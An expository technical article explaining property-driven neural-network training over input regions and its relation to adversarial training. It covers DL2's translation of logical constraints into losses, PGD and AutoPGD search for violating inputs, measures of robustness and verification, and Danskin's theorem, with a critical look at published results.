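# Property-driven training over input regions and its relation to adversarial training

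## Properties, input regions and violating inputs

Property-driven training aims to make a neural network obey a stated rule over a whole region of inputs, as well as fit a set of examples. A typical rule for an image classifier is that every image only slightly different from a given photograph must get the same label as the photograph. At each training step, the method searches the region for an input that breaks the rule, then adjusts the network to do better on that input. Adversarial training, the usual defence against deliberately altered images, does this for one particular rule. Researchers have since applied the same approach to other rules, such as rules for flight control. This raises the question of what the general method adds to adversarial training and when the two are the same.

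### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ that maps an input $x$, a list of $m$ numbers, to an output, a list of $n$ numbers. For an image, the input numbers are pixel values. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The weights are the network's parameters, written together as $\theta$. A classifier outputs one score per class and labels $x$ with the highest-scoring class.

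Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the desired one. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy. When the scores are probabilities, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Gradient descent computes how fast the loss changes with each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the dataset.

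We can also differentiate the loss with respect to the input $x$ while holding $\theta$ fixed. For each pixel, this gradient gives the direction in which a change would make the network's answer worse, so an attacker can use it to choose how to alter the input.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how little an attacker needs to change. They made networks misclassify images by adding hardly perceptible perturbations, which they found by maximizing the prediction error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what became the standard illustration, using GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They moved every pixel value by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

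$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L), \qquad \epsilon = 0.007.$$

That step is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. The picture looks the same to a person, but the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon" (the labels appear in a later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019)).

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear function to explain why such a small change can matter. If a unit computes $w \cdot x$ with $n$ weights of average magnitude $a$, then shifting every coordinate of $x$ by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the result by $\epsilon a n$. This increase grows with the number of coordinates, even though each coordinate moves by only $\epsilon$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 coordinates, so with weights of average magnitude 0.01 (a figure chosen for illustration),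 a shift of 0.007 increases the sum by about 10.5.

### Properties and their regions

A property, or specification, is a statement of the form

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

A property consists of a precondition $P$ on the input and a postcondition $Q$ on the output. The inputs that satisfy $P$ form the input region, and the property does not constrain the output for inputs outside it. A violating input, or counterexample, is an $x$ for which $P(x)$ holds and $Q(f(x))$ fails.

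For an image $\hat{x}$ with true label $y$, the precondition "$x$ lies within distance $\epsilon$ of $\hat{x}$" describes an ε-ball. Most work on images measures distance by the maximum norm, the largest change to any single pixel, which makes the ball a cube with sides of length $2\epsilon$. The postcondition might be that class $y$ keeps the highest score.

The other example is a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that receives five measurements (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) works through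 one property of this system. The precondition describes a distant and much slower intruder: the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second. The angles may take any permitted value. A high score marks bad advice, and the postcondition requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score. The input region is a box with fixed lower and upper bounds for each measurement and, unlike the cube around an image, it is not centred on a data point.

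Ordinary training on a dataset cannot enforce either property, because the region contains infinitely many points and the loss depends only on the network's outputs at the finitely many points in the dataset. Two networks that agree on every training image have the same loss, even if they disagree right beside one of those images. Some networks may happen to satisfy a property after ordinary training, but nothing in the training pushes them towards it. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) therefore call such training agnostic to the properties that someone later wants to verify.

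Adding random points from the region to the training data is a poor defence against attacks. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images, has 784 coordinates, so the cube around it has $2^{784}$ corners, roughly $10^{236}$. The attack above moves the digit to one particular corner. Random noise has an average effect of zero on any weighted sum, so it mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Adding random noise during training left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

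### The min-max objective

Training over a region therefore concentrates on its worst point. In general form the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x \in R(\hat{x})} \ell_Q(x, y; \theta)\Big].$$

$D$ is the data distribution and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $R(\hat{x})$ is the input region for the data point $\hat{x}$; for the ACAS Xu property, it is the same box for every data point. $\ell_Q$ measures how badly the output at $x$ fails the postcondition. The maximization inside the brackets searches over inputs with the parameters fixed, and the minimization outside changes the parameters to lower the loss at the input found. The literature describes this as a game between an optimizer, which picks $\theta$, and an adversary, which picks $x$ and is implemented as a search procedure inside the training loop.

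Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in this form, with the ordinary classification loss as $\ell_Q$ and an ε-ball as the region. They stress that the objective amounts to a guarantee if training solves it. With cross-entropy, for example, a worst-case loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ means that the true class has more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so no perturbation within the ball can change the predicted label.

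For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, the score $w \cdot x + b$, and the loss $\log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)})$. At the worst point in the cube, every coordinate is shifted by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin $y(w \cdot \hat{x} + b)$, so the margin falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Training can therefore minimize the worst-case loss without any search. The worst case matters even for a model this simple. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised a linear classifier's error in telling threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

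Deep networks have no such formula. The loss as a function of the input has many local maxima, and a gradient search ends at one of them. The loss found there is a lower bound on the true maximum, so training may be minimizing a value that understates the worst case.

Most implementations also keep the ordinary loss on the original data and weight it against the property loss. Without the ordinary loss, a useless network can satisfy some properties. For example, a network that returns the same scores for every input satisfies "small changes to the input cause small changes to the output".

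### A short history

Min-max problems of this type are much older than deep learning; Mądry and colleagues trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald. Their use in this field began with work on adversarial examples in 2013. Training on such examples was possible then, but finding each one required a slow optimization. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a faster, one-step method. Mądry and colleagues (2017, published 2018) replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and returns to the region after each. Their network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. In *DL2*, Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) generalized the postcondition by translating a logical formula into a loss and using PGD to look for counterexamples. Their system also accepts box-shaped regions,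 but in their training experiments they searched only balls around data points and line segments between them. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues combined box-shaped regions with a choice of several logics for translating formulas into losses, and used this method to train a controller for a gliding drone.

### Measuring success

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) separates three measures of how well a trained network satisfies its property. Earlier work often did not clearly distinguish them.

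| Measure | Source of the tested inputs | Reported number |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint accuracy | Random draws from the region around each test point | Share of draws that satisfy the postcondition |
| Constraint security | An attack, usually PGD, in each region | Share of test points where the attack's result still satisfies the postcondition |
| Constraint satisfaction | A formal verifier, which reasons about the entire region | Share of test points whose region provably holds no violating input |

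Constraint accuracy estimates how often an ordinary user would run into a violation, while constraint security estimates how often someone looking for a violation would find one. The two can differ greatly. Flinkow and colleagues trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way and checked whether its outputs changed by at most 0.05 when pixels changed by up to 0.3. The network classified 99.30% of test digits correctly. It satisfied the property 85.64% of the time under random sampling, but only 0.49% of the time under attack.

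Verification is a stricter test than attack. For the same network, property and test points, constraint satisfaction can never exceed constraint security, because an attack cannot find a violation where none exists. Casadio and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. For an ordinarily trained network, it confirmed that the label stayed correct throughout the ε-ball ($\epsilon = 0.1$) for only 1.5% of the images. Verification also takes a lot of computation. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all cases efficiently, and Casadio and colleagues had to cut their network's first layer from 100 neurons to 30 to make it manageable. A proof also covers only the mathematical model that the verifier analyses. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers may reason with real numbers while the running network uses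 rounded floating-point ones.

Fischer and colleagues report "constraint accuracy" in the DL2 paper, but for properties over a region they measure it with an adversarial search. Casadio and colleagues note that this is the measure they call "constraint security". The 99.96% that DL2 reports for robustness on MNIST was therefore measured under attack, which makes it a much stronger result than the same figure under random sampling would be.

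A single violating input disproves a property, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the network once. A search that finds no violating input does not prove that the property holds, however long it runs. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much higher losses, though Mądry and colleagues grant that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. Fischer and colleagues used DL2 to search for inputs with requested features, including an image close to a given one on which two large ImageNet classifiers disagree. All ten attempts at that search timed out after two minutes, so whether such images exist remained unknown.

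## How DL2 trains on a universally quantified constraint

The min-max objective needs a loss $\ell_Q$ for each postcondition $Q$. The ordinary classification loss works for an image classifier that must keep its label, but a rule such as "clear of conflict never has the highest score" has no standard loss. DL2, the 2019 system by Fischer and colleagues, builds a loss from the postcondition's formula and uses the same construction to search the region for violating inputs.

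### From a formula to a number

A DL2 constraint consists of comparisons between terms, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A term can be any real-valued expression that is differentiable almost everywhere in the input and the parameters, such as a constant, an output score or the distance between two outputs. DL2 assigns each constraint $\varphi$ a non-negative loss $L(\varphi)$ by these rules:

$$
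\begin{aligned}
L(t \le t') &= \max(t - t',\, 0)\\
L(t \ne t') &= \xi \cdot [t = t']\\
L(\varphi \wedge \psi) &= L(\varphi) + L(\psi)\\
L(\varphi \vee \psi) &= L(\varphi) \cdot L(\psi)
\end{aligned}
$$

The loss for $t \le t'$ is the amount by which $t$ exceeds $t'$, or 0 if it does not. The bracket $[t = t']$ equals 1 when the two terms are equal and 0 otherwise, and $\xi$ is a positive constant. Fischer and colleagues set $\xi$ to 1 and found that its value mattered little. DL2 rewrites $t = t'$ as "$t \le t'$ and $t' \le t$", which has the loss $|t - t'|$, and rewrites $t < t'$ as "$t \le t'$ and $t \ne t'$".

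No rule can compute the loss of a negated formula from the loss of the original formula. The constraint $t \le 10$ has a loss of 0 at both $t = 9$ and $t = 0$, but its negation, $t > 10$, should have a loss of 1 at $t = 9$ and 10 at $t = 0$. DL2 therefore pushes every "not" inward to the single comparisons before it computes any loss. For example, "not ($\varphi$ and $\psi$)" becomes "not $\varphi$, or not $\psi$", and "not ($t \le t'$)" becomes $t' < t$. As *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) states, "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" becomes "not $\varphi$, or $\psi$".

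Fischer and colleagues prove the main property of the translation, that $L(\varphi) = 0$ if and only if $\varphi$ holds. The proof builds up from the comparisons. A clipped comparison is zero exactly when the comparison holds. A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are, which matches "and". A product is zero if at least one factor is, which matches "or". In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) checked part of the result with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their proof covers formulas built from $\le$ and $=$ with "and" and "or". It leaves out $\ne$ and therefore the strict comparison $<$, both of which DL2 needs once it has pushed a "not" inward.

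DL2 translates the collision-avoidance rule "clear of conflict never has the highest score" into an "or" of four comparisons, because the rule holds when at least one of the four turning advisories scores higher. Suppose that clear of conflict scores 5 and the four turns score 3, 4, 4.5 and 2. The comparisons fail by 2, 1, 0.5 and 3, and the loss is the product of these amounts, 3. If the third turn rises above 5, its factor becomes zero, and so does the loss. Training pushes hardest on the turn closest to satisfying the rule, because the derivative of the product with respect to one factor is the product of the others. That derivative is 6 for the turn that trails by 0.5 and 1 for the turn that trails by 3.

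Only a loss of zero has a fixed meaning, however. If the network doubles all its scores, the ranking of the advisories stays the same, but each of the four factors doubles and the loss grows from 3 to 48. Writing the same condition twice with an "and" also doubles its loss. Since DL2 adds the logical loss to an ordinary training loss, these incidental differences in scale and wording affect how much weight a rule gets.

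The table of differentiable logics in the 2025 framework paper by Flinkow and colleagues lists DL2's "and" as a product and its "or" as a sum, which is almost certainly a slip. The table uses 0 for "true", so with a product, a conjunction would count as true whenever one of its parts is true. The original DL2 paper, the 2023 comparison and the Coq formalization all use a sum for "and".

Fischer and colleagues also chose the rules to suit gradient descent. They compare DL2 with Probabilistic Soft Logic, an older system that maps formulas to numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the constraint is $x_0 = 1$ and $x_1 = 1$, and the search starts at $(0.2, 0.2)$. The older system's loss is $\max(x_0 + x_1 - 1, 0)$, which is flat around that point, so gradient descent cannot move even though the constraint fails. DL2's loss is $|x_0 - 1| + |x_1 - 1|$, and gradient descent on it moves both numbers towards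 1.

### From "for all" to a trainer and an adversary

The rules above evaluate a formula at given inputs. They have no entry for "for all", which DL2 handles by restating the training problem. Let $x$ be a random draw from the data distribution $D$ (an image with its label, say, or a pair of images), and let $z$ be a further input that ranges over a set $A$. Fischer and colleagues start from the wish that the constraint should hold for every $z$ on as many data points as possible:

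$$\arg\max_\theta \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\forall z \in A:\ \varphi(x, z, \theta)\big].$$

A constraint fails to hold for every $z$ exactly when some $z$ violates it. Maximizing the probability above is therefore the same as minimizing the probability that a counterexample exists:

$$\arg\min_\theta \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists z \in A:\ \neg\varphi(x, z, \theta)\big].$$

Now let $[\neg\varphi]$ be 1 at a counterexample and 0 everywhere else. Its maximum over $A$ is 1 if $A$ contains a counterexample and 0 if it does not. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1, which gives

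$$\arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{z \in A}\, [\neg\varphi(x, z, \theta)]\Big].$$

If an adversary can find a maximizing point $z^*(x, \theta)$, the quantifier disappears, because the trainer only has to deal with that point:

$$\arg\max_\theta \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\varphi(x, z^*(x,\theta), \theta)\big].$$

Up to here every step is exact. But an indicator is flat wherever it does not jump, so gradient methods can do nothing with it. DL2 replaces it in both problems. The adversary minimizes the loss of the negated constraint, and the trainer minimizes the loss of the constraint itself at the point that the adversary found, averaged over the training set $T$:

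$$z^*(x,\theta) = \arg\min_{z \in A} L(\neg\varphi)(x, z, \theta), \qquad \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\big[L(\varphi)(x, z^*(x,\theta), \theta)\big].$$

For the adversary this costs nothing in principle. By the theorem, $L(\neg\varphi)$ is zero exactly at counterexamples, so if there is one, a perfect minimizer returns one. If there is none, every point serves equally well. The loss is in practice, where a gradient search may stop short of the minimum. (Maximizing $L(\varphi)$ would be an alternative way to search, and the two go flat in different places.)

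The original objective counts the data points with a counterexample, while DL2's replacement adds up the sizes of the violations. For example, on the same 100 images, one network might violate the constraint at a single image, by 5, and another at 20 images, by 0.1 each. The first network is far better under the original objective, with one failure against 20, but worse under DL2's, with a total loss of 5 against 2. The two objectives are certain to agree only on a network with no violations.

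### Taking the region out of the loss

In principle the region can be part of the formula, with $A$ as the whole input space. Fischer and colleagues consider the constraint "if $z$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, then the score of the true class $y$ at $z$ exceeds $\delta$". Its negation is "$z$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and the score is at most $\delta$". The adversary would then minimize

$$\max(0,\ \lVert x - z\rVert_\infty - \epsilon) \;+\; \max(0,\ \mathrm{score}_y(z) - \delta).$$

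This sum is hard to minimize because its terms have different magnitudes. With pixels between 0 and 1, the distance term cannot exceed 1, while the score term can reach 10 or more. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 2$, and $z$ is on the edge of the ball, where the true class scores 12. The loss is 10. A step that moves $z$ to a distance of 0.8 and lowers the score to 4 reduces the loss to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, but the new point lies far outside the ball and is not a counterexample. Fischer and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who reported in 2017 that gradient methods greedily reduce one such term and neglect the other.

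DL2 therefore removes the distance condition from the loss and enforces it by projection. After each step the search moves $z$ to the nearest point of the ball. In the maximum norm this only means clipping: any pixel that has strayed beyond $x_i - \epsilon$ or $x_i + \epsilon$ goes back to that limit. The condition then holds at the end of every step, and the loss has only the score left to reduce. In general DL2 looks for parts of the formula that confine $z$ to a convex set $B$ with a fast projection, and leaves the rest of the negated constraint as $\psi$:

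$$z^*(x,\theta) = \arg\min_{z \in B} L(\psi)(x, z, \theta).$$

The sets it recognizes in this way include balls in the maximum, Euclidean and $\ell_1$ norms, and line segments.

Extraction also shortens the loss. In one of DL2's search queries for a CIFAR-10 image, requiring every pixel value to lie between 0 and 255 takes 2 · 32 · 32 · 3 = 6,144 comparisons. When DL2 passes these to the optimizer as bounds, the loss has 11 terms left.

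If the distance condition stays inside $\varphi$, DL2's rules turn "if within $\epsilon$, then score above $\delta$" into an "or", whose loss is a product. At a counterexample $z^*$ strictly inside the ball, the trainer's loss is then the score violation multiplied by $\epsilon - \lVert x - z^*\rVert_\infty$. A violation just inside the edge would therefore add little to the loss, even though searches often end up there. Stating the region in the quantifier ("for all $z$ in the ball, the score exceeds $\delta$") avoids this problem, and Fischer and colleagues write the ball constraints they train on this way.

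### The training loop

Algorithm 1 of the DL2 paper combines these pieces. Its inputs are a training set, the network parameters and a constraint $\varphi(x, z, \theta)$.

1. Before training starts, DL2 splits the constraint into the convex set $B$ and the remaining condition $\psi$.
2. It draws a mini-batch of training samples.
3. For each sample $x$ it runs PGD for a set number of steps to find a point $z^*$ in $B$ with as low an $L(\psi)$ as possible.
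4. It holds $z^*$ fixed, computes the gradient of $L(\varphi)(x, z^*, \theta)$ with respect to the parameters, and updates them.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of epochs.

If a constraint mentions only training samples, it has no $z$, so DL2 skips step 3 and computes the loss directly. Fischer and colleagues also added cross-entropy on the original data in all their experiments. For the ball constraints, the appendix lists a logical loss weight of 0.2 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

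### Robustness and Lipschitz results

Fischer and colleagues tested two requirements on image classifiers. Each had one version that applied to pairs of training images and another that applied to balls. They call the ball version "global", though every ball surrounds a training image. They also trained with constraints on class groups, class similarity, interpolated images and distances in graphs.

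- Robustness over pairs: if two training images are close in Euclidean distance, the KL divergence between the network's outputs, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, stays below a bound.
- Robustness over balls: for every valid image $z$ within $\epsilon$ of a training image, the log-probability of the true class exceeds a threshold $\delta$.
- Lipschitz over pairs: the distance between the score vectors of two training images is less than $L$ times the distance between the images.
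- Lipschitz over balls: the same inequality for every $z$ in the ball around one training image and every $z'$ in the ball around another, so the adversary searches for two inputs at once.

The experiments used a network with six convolutional and two linear layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Each training run lasted 200 epochs. The reported results come from whichever of the last 25 epochs had the highest product of prediction accuracy and constraint accuracy. The baseline used cross-entropy alone.

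| Requirement | Dataset | Prediction accuracy, baseline → DL2 (%) | Constraint accuracy, baseline → DL2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, pairs | MNIST | 99.57 → 98.26 | 97.90 → 99.41 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.33 → 88.13 | 94.50 → 98.36 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 92.11 → 89.46 | 91.39 → 95.46 |
| Robustness, balls | MNIST | 99.56 → 99.60 | 0.00 → 99.96 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.56 → 92.93 | 0.00 → 99.91 |
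| | CIFAR-10 | 92.18 → 92.18 | 0.00 → 99.95 |
| Lipschitz, pairs | MNIST | 99.54 → 97.90 | 9.65 → 99.90 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.66 → 89.08 | 5.62 → 99.78 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 91.39 → 90.57 | 5.00 → 99.41 |
| Lipschitz, balls | MNIST | 99.62 → 99.56 | 0.00 → 100.00 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79 → 81.10 | 0.00 → 98.64 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 92.11 → 92.05 | 0.00 → 99.55 |

Training with the ball constraints raises constraint accuracy from zero to nearly perfect. Prediction accuracy hardly changes in five of six cases, but it falls by 11.7 points with the Lipschitz constraint on Fashion-MNIST. Fischer and colleagues expected some loss of accuracy, since other researchers had found the same with adversarial training, but they do not explain why this case is so much worse. The Lipschitz results are also hard to compare across datasets, because the limit $L$ for the balls was 0.1 on MNIST, 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST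 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

The two Lipschitz rows for CIFAR-10 can be compared because both use $L = 1.0$. The ball version is stricter because each ball contains its own training image, so a network that satisfies the ball version also satisfies the pair version. Yet the ball version lowered prediction accuracy by 0.06 points, compared with 0.82 for the pair version, and its constraint accuracy was slightly higher. This suggests that the five-step search used here was not finding the hard cases.

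The search also makes training slow. Fischer and colleagues put the overhead per epoch at roughly 2 times for constraints on training points and roughly 10 times for constraints over balls. Their timings range from 1.6 to 2.5 times for the pair constraints, and from about 6 times (Lipschitz, MNIST) to 61 times (robustness, MNIST, 866 seconds per epoch against 14) for the ball constraints. At the slowest rate, 200 epochs on MNIST take about 48 hours instead of 47 minutes. Fischer and colleagues attribute the overhead to the projection steps, but clipping pixels takes little compute. The number of search steps seems to explain the robustness timings better, because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. The MNIST search took 50 steps and had an overhead of 61 times, while the CIFAR-10 search took seven steps and had an overhead of 10 times. The Lipschitz timings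 fit this explanation less well, since MNIST and Fashion-MNIST used the same architecture and the same 50 steps but had overheads of 6 and 53 times.

### What the 99.95% measures

The CIFAR-10 robustness row appears to show a large improvement over the network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. That attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The appendix gives $\epsilon = 0.3$ for DL2, with pixels between 0 and 1, so an attacker can move each pixel by up to 30% of its range. If these figures are right, DL2 more than doubled that accuracy against perturbations almost ten times as large, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

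The DL2 network's constraint accuracy of 99.95% on CIFAR-10 cannot be the share of test images that the network labels correctly throughout the ball. Each ball contains the unaltered image, and the network mislabels 7.82% of those, so that share can be at most 92.18%. The same holds on Fashion-MNIST, where constraint accuracy is 99.91% and the limit is 92.93%, and by a smaller margin on MNIST.

The threshold does not clear this up, because the appendix gives $\delta = 0.52$ as the lower bound on the log-probability. A log-probability is never above 0, so no network could satisfy the constraint as printed. Perhaps $\delta$ was meant as a probability of 0.52. In that case the constraint implies a correct label, and for at least 7.77% of the test images the centre of the ball violated the constraint and the measurement did not detect it. Alternatively, the threshold in the experiments may have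 been much lower, in which case a network could satisfy the constraint and still give the wrong label.

The strength of the search also matters, and Fischer and colleagues describe only the search they used in training, which took seven steps on CIFAR-10, not the one they used at test time. The training search was evidently strong enough to break the baseline on every image. Its failure to find a violation is much weaker evidence when the network was trained on that same search's output.

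In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues used DL2's loss to train an MNIST network for a related requirement, a limit on how much its output may change. Their ordinarily trained network met this limit for only 0.49% of test digits under attack. With DL2's loss and a search of 20 steps and 30 random restarts, that share rose to 92.38%, while prediction accuracy fell by 2.3 points to 96.96%.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, then tested DL2-trained networks with the formal verifier Marabou. Their requirement was close to DL2's own robustness constraint. The true class had to score above a fixed threshold everywhere in the ball, on MNIST, with a much smaller $\epsilon$ of 0.1. Across five training runs, 100.0% of test images passed under attack. On a random subset of the test images, Marabou proved the property for only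 24.2% on average and hit its 30-second limit on another 29.2%. That leaves close to half of the subset, for which Marabou found a violating input that the attack had missed. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that DL2's clipped comparison partly causes this gap, because its gradient vanishes as soon as the constraint holds at the current point.

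## Searching a region for violating inputs

When an attack misses violations, as the attack on the DL2-trained networks did, it may never have moved from its starting point. Training uses the same kind of search, so a weak search can undermine both the training and the test.

### Projected gradient descent step by step

PGD searches a region $B$ for the input $z$ with the highest score $s(z)$. The score can be the cross-entropy for the true label, or any other number that grows as the property gets closer to failing.

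1. Choose a start point in the region, either the data point itself or a random point.
2. Run the network on the current point to compute the score (a forward pass), then compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input (a backward pass).
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step size $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result back into the region.
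5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and return the last point or the best one seen.
6. If the budget allows, restart from other random points and keep the best result.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi_B\big(z_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z s(z_k))\big).$$

For a box with lower bounds $l_i$ and upper bounds $u_i$, the projection $\Pi_B$ clamps each coordinate separately:

$$\Pi_B(z)_i = \min(\max(z_i, l_i),\, u_i).$$

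Because each step uses only the sign of the gradient, a coordinate with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. This suits a cube, where every coordinate can vary by the same amount. Some versions follow the raw gradient instead. *Equal Improvability* (2022), which uses PGD to solve a fairness problem, does this and then projects in the same way.

For images, pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The intersection of two boxes is a box, so this only tightens the bounds. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, a pixel of value 0.9 may range from 0.6 to 1, and a black pixel from 0 to 0.3. The 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues stores a lower and an upper bound for every coordinate alongside each training example, so the same code handles cubes and other boxes.

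A single step size works poorly for a box that is much wider in some coordinates than in others. In the collision-avoidance property, the distance to the intruder can vary by thousands of feet, but each angle by only a few radians. A step size that crosses an angle's range in ten steps would hardly change the distance. Scaling each coordinate's step to the width of its range solves this.

The step size matters even in one dimension. Suppose the score is $h(z) = 0.2 - 20(z - 0.15)^2$ on the interval $|z| \le 0.3$, and any positive score is a violation. The score peaks at $z = 0.15$ with a value of 0.2. Starting from 0, PGD with a step of 0.1 moves to 0.1 and then to 0.2, where the slope is negative, so it moves back to 0.1. It keeps alternating between these two points and never reaches a score above 0.15.

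AutoPGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, adjusts the step size during the search. It starts with large steps and adds momentum, so each move includes part of the previous one. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the score or if the best score has stalled. In the example, one halving takes the search from 0.1 to the peak at 0.15. The user only has to choose the number of steps and restarts. Flinkow and colleagues use a modified version in their framework because the success of ordinary PGD depends heavily on well-chosen settings.

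### Single-step search and the cost of more steps

The panda attack from 2014, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is PGD with one step of size $\epsilon$, starting from the data point. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) describes PGD in the maximum norm as multi-step FGSM.

FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear model, but it can fail badly when used to train a deep network. On the score $h$ above, the slope at 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to $z = 0.3$. The score there is −0.25, so FGSM finds no violation, although every point between 0.05 and 0.25 violates the property. Training on FGSM's points constrains the network only at those points, so it can learn a loss surface that curves the same way. Its accuracy against FGSM then stays high while its accuracy against PGD collapses to almost zero, sometimes within one epoch. Researchers call this catastrophic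 overfitting. A random start before the single step delays the collapse but does not reliably prevent it. The 17.9% error that Goodfellow and colleagues reported after training on attacked digits was measured against the same one-step attack, so it does not show how the network would have performed against a longer search.

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass per batch. A search with $K$ steps and $R$ restarts adds $K \times R$ of each, and the parameter update at the points found takes one more forward and backward pass. FGSM training therefore takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and training with ten PGD steps takes about eleven times as much.

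DL2 also computes cross-entropy on the original data, for a total of $K + 2$ passes in each direction. By this count, training should take 52 times as long with 50 search steps and 9 times as long with seven. For robustness, Fischer and colleagues measured 61 times as long on MNIST, with 50 steps, and 10 times as long on CIFAR-10, with seven. Fashion-MNIST, also with 50 steps, took 38 times as long, so the number of passes is only a rough guide to running time.

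Each restart repeats the search, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of restarts. Flinkow and colleagues used 20 steps and 30 restarts on MNIST, so each search took 600 forward and 600 backward passes. For their drone controller they used 50 steps and 80 restarts, or 4,000 passes in each direction. This is practical because the controller has only two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. For larger networks, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that people usually end the search early by setting a small limit on the number of steps.

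### Why training can use the gradient at the point found

The worst point that the search finds depends on the parameters $\theta$, so it may move when training changes $\theta$. A parameter change therefore seems to affect the worst-case loss in two ways, by changing the loss at the old point and by moving the worst point. Training computes only the first effect. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which that is enough.

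Let $\varphi(\theta) = \max_{z \in B} \ell(\theta, z)$ be the worst-case loss. The theorem needs a region that is closed and bounded, and a loss whose gradient with respect to $\theta$ exists and changes continuously with both $\theta$ and $z$. If exactly one point $z^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, z^*).$$

The movement of $z^*$ does not contribute to the gradient in $\theta$ because $z^*$ maximises the loss over the region. If $z^*$ is inside the region, the loss is flat there, so a small movement does not change the loss to first order. If $z^*$ is at a corner of a box and the loss is still rising outwards, a small change in $\theta$ does not move $z^*$.

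For example, let $\ell(\theta, z) = \theta z - 0.4$ on $|z| \le 0.3$. For positive $\theta$, the worst point is $z^* = 0.3$ and the worst-case loss is $0.3\theta - 0.4$, which has slope 0.3 in $\theta$. The gradient of $\ell$ with respect to $\theta$ is $z$, which is also 0.3 at $z^*$.

Real training breaks the assumptions of Danskin's theorem. ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in networks, has a kink at zero, so the gradient is not continuous everywhere. This is a minor problem because a network is rarely evaluated exactly at a kink. The more serious problem is that PGD may return a point that is not the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply for this reason, but observes that adversarial training still works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in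 training.

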